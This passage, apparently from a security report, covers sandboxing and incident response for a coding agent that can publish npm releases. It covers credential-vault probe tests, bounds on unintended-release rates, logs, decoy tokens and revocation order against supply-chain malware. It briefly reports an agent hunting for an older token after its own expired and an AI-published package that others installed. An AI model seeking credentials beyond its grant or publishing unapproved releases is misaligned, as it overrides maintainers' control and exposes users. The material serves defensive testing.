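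The publishing test needs a valid token for the test registry. Without one, the npm client stops before it contacts the registry, so the failure doesn't test the network rules. The allowlist should treat the test registry the same way as npm's registry. The release job must then be able to publish the same archive to the test registry, which shows that the registry was working.

Testing a push to the main branch is risky on the real repository, because the push starts a real release if the branch protection is missing. The company should run the test on a copy of the repository with the same rules and a release job that points to the test registry. This test doesn't cover npm's own settings, so the company can also register an empty package on npm and confirm that its trusted publishing token can stage a version but not publish one.

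The search for credentials takes seconds, so every run can start with it. The full test is worth repeating after any change to the image, the proxy or the network policy.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues published a test of this kind, which they ran on 27 September 2026 on Security Vault, the product of their own company, Corvic. The agent's code names a connector, a stored configuration for one outside service, and the vault adds the credential to requests to that service's address.

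The researchers ran 16 probes across two experiments, each with one connector. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand, and all 16 had the expected security result. In the GitHub experiment, the code requested the name of the signed-in account without sending a credential. GitHub returned the name, so the vault must have supplied the credential. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations, or in the responses from three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive. OpenAI's API responded that authentication was missing, and the AWS and Google metadata endpoints didn't respond within six seconds.

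The other connector, for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic data service, FRED, didn't work. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the vault had stored the key for the authorization header, so FRED rejected the request. No credential leaked, and the researchers scored security separately from whether a connector worked, so the total stayed at 16 out of 16.

This failure makes the rest of the FRED experiment less convincing. The echo services returned no key, but no authenticated call succeeded either, so the vault may not have been adding the key to any request. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because it had a working call and used two of the echo services.

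The researchers say they didn't repeat the probes or run many at once. They also didn't test redirects, domains that change address between the check and the connection, the capture of refreshed login tokens, MCP sessions, browser tools or an approved service that an attacker has taken over. Nor did they verify how the vault encrypts data, how it separates customers, what its administrators can access or whether its audit log is complete. Redirects are probably the most important gap for a buyer to close, because an approved service can use one to send a request elsewhere, and poorly written software may send the credential with it.

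The probes were fixed scripts, and no agent was trying to misuse the vault. Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt injection benchmark against it. Ghosh acknowledges the same limit in his own tests, since nobody has yet instructed a capable agent to escape his sandbox.

### What 300 clean runs show

Scripts can test the controls, but how often the agent itself causes an unintended release is a question about many runs. Suppose the company runs the real agent 300 times on realistic tasks in a copy of the setup, and no unintended release occurs. The 3/n rule applied earlier to the UK tests approximates the 95 per cent upper bound. The exact bound is the rate p at which 300 independent runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of all being clean:

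(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent, or about 100 unintended releases in 10,000 runs, though it may be far lower. Even if the rate were one in a thousand, or ten releases in 10,000 runs, a test of this size would find no releases about three times in four. To bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean runs.

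The bound also depends on the runs being independent and representative. If all 300 start from the same bug report, they provide little evidence about other reports. A new model or tool makes the old runs less relevant. The bound doesn't cover an attacker, who can keep trying different reports until one works.

Corvic's 16 probes all passed, but they do not support a bound of this kind. Putting 16 into the formula gives about 17 per cent, which is meaningless here because the researchers chose the probes to cover different parts of the vault and did not draw them at random from the requests that agents make. Several probes also test the same mechanism, so one fault could make all of those fail. Kenney and colleagues say that no confidence interval would be meaningful.

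The company should count attempted releases as well as completed ones. If the agent asked for a bad release in six of the 300 runs and a maintainer refused each time, the maintainer has made only six relevant decisions, and six correct refusals are compatible with a maintainer error rate of up to 39 per cent.

### What the logs must record

After an incident, the company has to work out what happened from its logs. For each action that leaves the sandbox, six facts matter most:

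| Record | Example | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run 347, started for the leap-year bug | Finding everything else the same run did |
| Identity | The agent's account and the maintainer who started it | Establishing whose authority the run used |
| Destination | `api.github.com`, with the method and path | Finding where data went |
| Credential | The token's name and fingerprint | Revoking the right one |
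| Artifact | Hash of the commit or archive | Identifying exactly what went out |
| Approval | Who approved which hash, or which rule allowed it | Finding the check that failed |

People often forget to log the use of a credential. In the Docker Sandboxes flaw, the log showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. The log should give the credential's name, never its value. Kenney and colleagues advise removing authorization headers, cookies and signed URLs from logs while keeping the policy decision and the identifiers that link records.

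The agent must not be able to edit the log. In Ghosh's system, a separate program outside the sandbox signs each record, and the system stops the sandbox if it can't save an important record. Otherwise a gap in the log could mean that nothing happened or that an event wasn't recorded. Even an intact record can be wrong, because Ghosh found in random-input tests that a program could name a second site inside a request to an approved host. The proxy added the real secret to the request, and a server at the approved host might have forwarded it to the second site, while the record named only the approved host. He fixed the flaw, but it is a good reason to compare the proxy's log with the outside service's own log.

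Ghosh's records also cover only what crosses the sandbox's boundary. A script that runs a hundred commands inside can appear as a single entry.

The company's logs will not record a release that an intruder publishes from another computer. In May 2026, attackers released malicious versions of durabletask, a Python package from Microsoft. According to StepSecurity, they uploaded the versions directly to PyPI; nobody had pushed the version tag that starts the package's release workflow, and no workflow ran that day. A scheduled job could catch this by listing every version of harbour-dates on npm and raising an alarm if one lacks a matching workflow run or approval. If the approval was on record, the job would miss an attack like the one on keyv, in which the project's own workflow built code that already contained the malware.

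### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key with no rights or legitimate use, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. A credential proxy's placeholder already works this way. If a program sends it to the wrong host or in the wrong header, Ghosh's proxy blocks the request and records the secret's name, the destination and the reason. The proxy can do this only for traffic it decrypts. On other connections, the placeholder can leave undetected, although whoever receives it can't use it.

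The company can also plant a decoy npm token in an old settings file inside the sandbox. Trying the token would set off an alarm, whether it was tried by a thief who had collected the file or by an agent like the one in the first section, which looked for an older token when its own had expired. The decoy has to be for a service that reports failed attempts to the company, or for a server the company runs. If each run had a different decoy, the company could tell which run leaked it.

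The alarm should go off only when the decoy key is used, because an agent may open the settings file containing it for an innocent reason. A genuine alarm doesn't show whether the agent or a hostile library took the key, and a leak may not trigger the alarm, since a thief may never try that key. The acceptance test should use the decoy once to check that the alarm works.

### Stopping the run and ending its access

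After a leak or an unintended release, the company should stop the run, revoke credentials and sessions, remove the release, warn the people who installed it, rebuild from clean images and look for other changes. If an agent has only published a broken version, the logs may show that no credential leaked, but it is safer to assume that one did until somebody has checked them.

The first step in stopping a run is to cut its network connection. Ghosh's system closes the network as soon as any stop begins, so that the proxy can't add a secret to a last request while the sandbox shuts down. It can also pause the virtual machine instead of destroying it, which preserves the memory as evidence. The harbour-dates company should also cancel any release jobs the run started, because those jobs run on other machines.

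Revoking every token at once can cause further damage, because some recent malware runs an attacker's commands when a stolen token stops working. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that the keyv malware left a background program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds and ran whatever command the attacker had supplied once GitHub rejected it. In the earlier TanStack attack, a similar program deleted the user's home directory, according to iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package*. The technique was still in use in November, when *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) described a Ruby package that could wipe files after a revocation.

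Marinho therefore recommends isolating the machine, copying the evidence, removing the malware and only then revoking tokens. Isolation is safe because the malware gets no reply from GitHub, so it never receives a rejection. The company should have its proxy drop connections silently during isolation. If the proxy returns its own error instead, as Ghosh's does for forbidden addresses, the malware might treat that as a sign that the token has been revoked.

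Delaying revocation gives the thief more time to use a stolen token. With a disposable sandbox, the delay lasts only seconds and there is little on the disk to lose. The choice is harder if the bad package also ran on developers' laptops that nobody has found yet. From Marinho's description, the program monitored only the GitHub token, so the company could probably turn off publishing on npm in the meantime. He still advises leaving every token alone until the machine is clean, then revoking the npm token first to stop further releases.

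Revocation has to cover more than stored secrets, as StepSecurity warned after the agent-framework compromise. A service that receives an identity token from GitHub checks GitHub's signature and the expiry time, not the company's stored secrets, so changing those secrets doesn't cancel a token that GitHub has already issued. To stop new releases by this route, the company has to remove the trusted publishing configuration from npm, then wait a few minutes for any publishing token that npm has already issued to expire.

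Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page on deleting keys for service accounts (accounts used by software), explains that deleting a key doesn't revoke short-lived credentials already issued from it. Removing permissions from the account or role can cut off access before those credentials expire, because the cloud provider checks permissions when a request arrives.

Deleted credentials can also keep working for a while. Aikido, a security company, found that Google API keys worked for up to 23 minutes after deletion, while service account keys stopped after about five seconds. The delay varied with the location of the server that received the request, so one rejected request doesn't prove that a key has stopped working everywhere.

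In September 2026, the US standards agency NIST published guidance on these problems, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) had drafted as *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. Wes (2026), in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, draws on it for a practical measure, the time from the revocation command until the last important system refuses access. The harbour-dates company can rehearse this by revoking a test token, continuing to send harmless requests from two places and noting when the last one succeeds. In a real incident, it should keep the old token somewhere safe until the same check has passed, which would also show whether somebody had deleted the wrong token, as happened at Cline.

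### Removing the release and warning users

The company should block further publishing to npm before it withdraws the bad version. In the agent-framework case, the attacker uploaded a second release two minutes after PyPI quarantined the first, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

If npm won't let the company delete the version, the company can deprecate it and move the `latest` tag to a safe one. The company should also publish a clean version with a higher number, so that automatic updates replace the bad one. Deepwatch, a security company, also advises removing the bad version from company mirrors. It told keyv users to specify an older version instead of `latest`, because the malware kept publishing new releases under that tag.

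A warning has to go out before the full investigation is finished, because other people's machines can run a new package within the hour, as they did with the one Claude published on PyPI. The first notice needs the exact version numbers, the hours when they were available, what the code can do and how to check for it. If the code reacts to revoked tokens, the notice also has to include instructions to isolate machines before revoking any tokens, because revoking them first could cause damage.

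npm doesn't give the company a list of everyone who installed harbour-dates, so the notice has to be public. Many of the people affected won't recognise the package's name. Marinho traces how keyv reaches users of ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, through two other packages that few of them have heard of. The notice should therefore ask people to search their lockfiles, which list indirect dependencies too. After the agent-framework compromise, IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* recommended checking build logs and network records as well. It also noted that the public download figures covered the whole project and didn't show how many people had installed the two bad versions.

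### Rebuilding and looking for other changes

Marinho recommends rebuilding any machine that ran the malicious code instead of cleaning it, because a list of known files may be incomplete. For harbour-dates, this means starting from an image built before the incident, identified by its digest, and discarding the package cache and any snapshots made since. A rebuild doesn't revoke credentials, so a GitHub token that somebody created on the old machine still works until its owner deletes it on GitHub.

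The last step is to check what else the intruder or the agent changed while it had access. On GitHub, the maintainers should look for new tokens, keys and collaborators, and for edits to workflow files. On npm, they should check the maintainer list and the trusted publishing configurations. Wes describes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which testers used a stolen token to create a new application credential. The new credential remained in place after the first response because the defenders had concentrated on the user's account.

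The maintainers should also examine any suspect copy of the source code, but in a fresh sandbox without credentials, not with an ordinary coding agent on a laptop. The keyv attackers added settings to the project's repository that made some code editors and coding agents run the malware when somebody opened the folder, even without installing anything. Marinho notes that this could catch a security engineer who had downloaded the repository to investigate.

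It helps to set the period to search. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes the software agency's plan for responding to the May attacks, which included reviewing cloud access logs from 29 April to 12 May. The agency also scanned every employee's computer centrally rather than relying on people to check their own. Harbour-dates has only a few machines, but its maintainers should still search from the start of the run, or from the first bad dependency if that came earlier, until the last old credential stopped working.

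An incomplete response can lead to a second incident. In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into official releases of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. According to Microsoft, they got in with access left over from an earlier incident that nobody had fully cleaned up.
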